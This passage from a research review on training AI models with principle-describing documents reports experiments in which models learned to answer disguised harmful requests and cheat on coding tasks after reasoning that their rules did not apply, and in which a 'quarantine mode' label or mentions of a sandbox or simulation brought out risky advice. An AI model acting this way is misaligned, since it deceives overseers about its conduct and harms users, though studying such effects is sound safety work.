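| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 43 | 75 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 37 | 90 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | not tested | 89 | 17 |

When the demonstrations were ambiguous, more documents generally helped. Gemma 3 12B needed more than 1 million tokens of documents to show any visible effect, and 50 million tokens raised its rule-following to 65 percent. GLM-4.5-Air did not improve further beyond 190 million tokens. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, hardly responded to any amount.

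The number of documents made little difference when the demonstrations contradicted them. Using five times as many documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's result from 13 to 17 percent, which could be chance, since nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Even without training on documents about the charter, the control models based on Gemma 3 27B varied from 26 to 43 percent.

The same experiments also allow a direct comparison between documents and clear demonstrations. The next table adds models whose 164 replacement demonstrations favored the charter, using the largest amount of documents for which all four versions exist:

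| Model | Neither | Documents only | 164 clear demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 65 | 65 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43 | 75 | 85 | 91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37 | 90 | 77 | 92 |

For this task, 164 demonstrations of the wanted behavior in cases where the motives conflict had roughly the same effect as 50 to 190 million tokens of documents. A developer who can provide such demonstrations should do so. Documents are most useful when these cases are impossible to demonstrate or too numerous to list.

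A developer also has to look for contrary demonstrations that nobody planned. Suppose 2 percent of Alder's fine-tuning conversations show an assistant saying a job is finished when one step failed. Reviewers who check conversations one at a time could easily miss this. Judging by the dispatch task, removing those conversations would improve Alder's honesty more than writing five times as many documents about honesty.

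#### Rules that no demonstration shows

The documents covered all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew. In another experiment, the demonstrations all favored the charter, but only five of the rules decided a case. Models trained on both the documents and the demonstrations followed these five almost perfectly, and so did the control models, which had learned them from the demonstrations alone. For the other two rules, the documents raised rule-following from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B.

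Even this partial success depended on worked examples inside the documents. About half of the documents applied the rules to a specific case, and the rest only described them. When the researchers replaced the worked examples for the two undemonstrated rules with the same amount of description, the gains shrank. In a similar test with Gemma 3 12B, using ambiguous demonstrations, documents with worked examples raised rule-following from 22 to 65 percent, while descriptions alone raised it to 37 percent. Much of the documents' apparent effect may therefore come from the worked examples, which are in effect demonstrations.

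In a second invented setting, training on demonstrations made models less likely to follow rules that the demonstrations didn't use. "Python 4" is a fictional version of the programming language with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and writing AND and OR in capitals. The documents taught all eight, but the demonstrations used only four. After 200 million tokens of documents, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four in 75 percent of tests. The rate fell to 68 percent after 256 demonstrations and 50 percent after 1,024. In a model with 12 billion parameters, it fell from 48 to 9 percent.

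None of these demonstrations broke a rule. After training on a thousand programs that lacked a certain feature, the model may have learned that programs don't have it. If so, a developer could weaken a principle by leaving it out of the demonstrations.

#### Repeating the cheese and agent experiments

Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce the cheese result in six models. They asked whether documents and cheese conversations have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. With T for the strength of the value in the tests, the measure is

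T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 0.30 on the value with neither documents nor conversations, 0.45 with documents alone, 0.35 with conversations alone and 0.60 with both. If the two effects added up, the model with both would have scored 0.50. The measure is the difference between 0.60 and 0.50, which is 0.10.

Testing six models on two values gave twelve results. Seven were above zero, one of them only marginally, and the other five could have been chance. Llama showed a combined effect of 0.16 for the pro-American value and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo showed the opposite pattern. In several cases, the documents changed the model's opinions even without the cheese conversations. The reproduction was approximate, because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and each version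 was trained only once. Still, the clear separation of the two motives in the original experiment doesn't seem to be a reliable result of the method.

The agent result held up better. Baines and colleagues tested the models Li and colleagues had released and found similar rates of harmful actions. They then replaced some of the roughly 10,000 demonstrations with answers that violated the spec. For Qwen2.5, replacing 2 percent raised the rate of harmful actions from 6 to 31 percent. Without the documents, the rate was 65 percent. When 20 percent were replaced, the model trained on the documents reached 67 percent, the level of a model with neither kind of training. Qwen3 reached that level only when 80 percent were replaced.

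In this case, the documents protected the model against a small number of bad examples. One likely reason is that the other 98 percent of the demonstrations supported the spec, whereas the other demonstrations in the dispatch task supported neither motive. This is encouraging for developers, whose demonstrations usually support the principles they want the model to learn.

Other reasons not to generalize too far from the dispatch task are that it is artificial, it offers only two motives, and the models had much less post-training than commercial assistants. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading developers have better, unpublished versions of the method.

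### When later rewards favor something else

Reinforcement learning can make a model depart from the documents it was trained on, even without demonstrations that contradict them. Baines and colleagues tested this with Gemma 4 26B. They took the parameter changes that the charter documents had caused in the base model, added them to the released assistant, and then rewarded it for correct assignments in cases where both motives agree. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised rule-following by only about 8 percentage points over the control, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

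When the model could reason first, it often went through the charter's criteria and sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the documents, but it still chose the cheapest crew. It still knew the criteria, but the rewards had not taught it to base its choice on them. Following the charter and choosing the lowest price earned the same reward, and choosing the lowest price is probably the simpler habit to learn.

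Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied rewards that directly oppose the documents. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, a short constitution through documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. They then used more reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking the constitution, either by answering harmful requests disguised in a certain way or by cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to do both. Its earlier training slowed it in learning to answer the harmful requests, but by the end it gave harmful answers nearly as often as a model that had never learned the constitution. Before most of these answers, it reasoned that its rules did not cover the request.

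Some of the earlier training survived, as the models still cheated less than the original on written tasks that looked nothing like the coding ones. But giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference. That seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that reasons made models less likely to reinterpret their rules. However, Li and colleagues tested the model in new situations after supportive training, whereas Khursheed and colleagues rewarded it for breaking the rules. The only substantive reason in Khursheed and colleagues' constitutions was that good conduct serves American interests, and a more convincing one might better withstand such training.

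### Explaining bad examples in advance

Even if documents can't outweigh contrary examples, they might change what the model learns from those examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token to mark a "quarantine" mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about this mode, plus an equal amount of replay data. In the documents, AI systems behave badly for research purposes in this mode and normally outside it.

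After ordinary instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice on money, health or extreme sports. The prompt placed every conversation in quarantine mode. They hoped the model would attribute the bad advice to the mode and not to its own character. They then tested the model without the quarantine token.

The model gave risky advice in 21 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same prompts but was not trained on the documents. On six broader tests of misbehavior, the average fell from 41 to 17 percent. Useful features of the conversations still carried over. For example, when the bad advice was in German, the model also used German outside the mode.

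More documents did not always help. O'Brien and colleagues trained nine models on different amounts:

| Tokens of documents | Risky advice | Broader misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Little change | Little change |
| 300 million | 26 percent | 19 percent |
| 1.8 billion | 38 percent | 26 percent |

The model with 300 million tokens did best. It repeated the main recipe with a fresh sample of documents and came out 5 points worse on risky advice. The smaller differences may therefore be noise, but the rise to 38 percent probably isn't. The researchers suspect that the model learned increasingly from the bad behavior in the documents and less from the statement that the behavior belongs to a special mode. This would be another case of models learning from a vivid example but not from the qualification that accompanies it.

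The best amount for one model may also be wrong for another. The same recipe had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model, and in a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced broader misbehavior but not risky advice. In the 120-billion-parameter model, even documents about a harmless mode, in which the AI relates everything to baking, reduced misbehavior somewhat. Part of the benefit therefore came from giving the bad conversations a distinctive label, whatever the documents said about it.

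The risky behavior also leaked into prompts without the mode's special token. Telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised risky advice from 21 to 51 percent. Mentioning a sandbox or a simulation had a similar but smaller effect. An assistant could easily come across such words in ordinary work.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the documents, which took 300 million tokens, with a much simpler method that takes a few sentences to write. The prompt during fine-tuning tells the model to give harmful advice, and the developer later removes that instruction. This method reduced risky advice more than the documents did and reduced broader misbehavior about as much. With reinforcement learning, the documents gave more consistent protection in one setting, but the prompt did better in another, where the model also had to follow formatting instructions.
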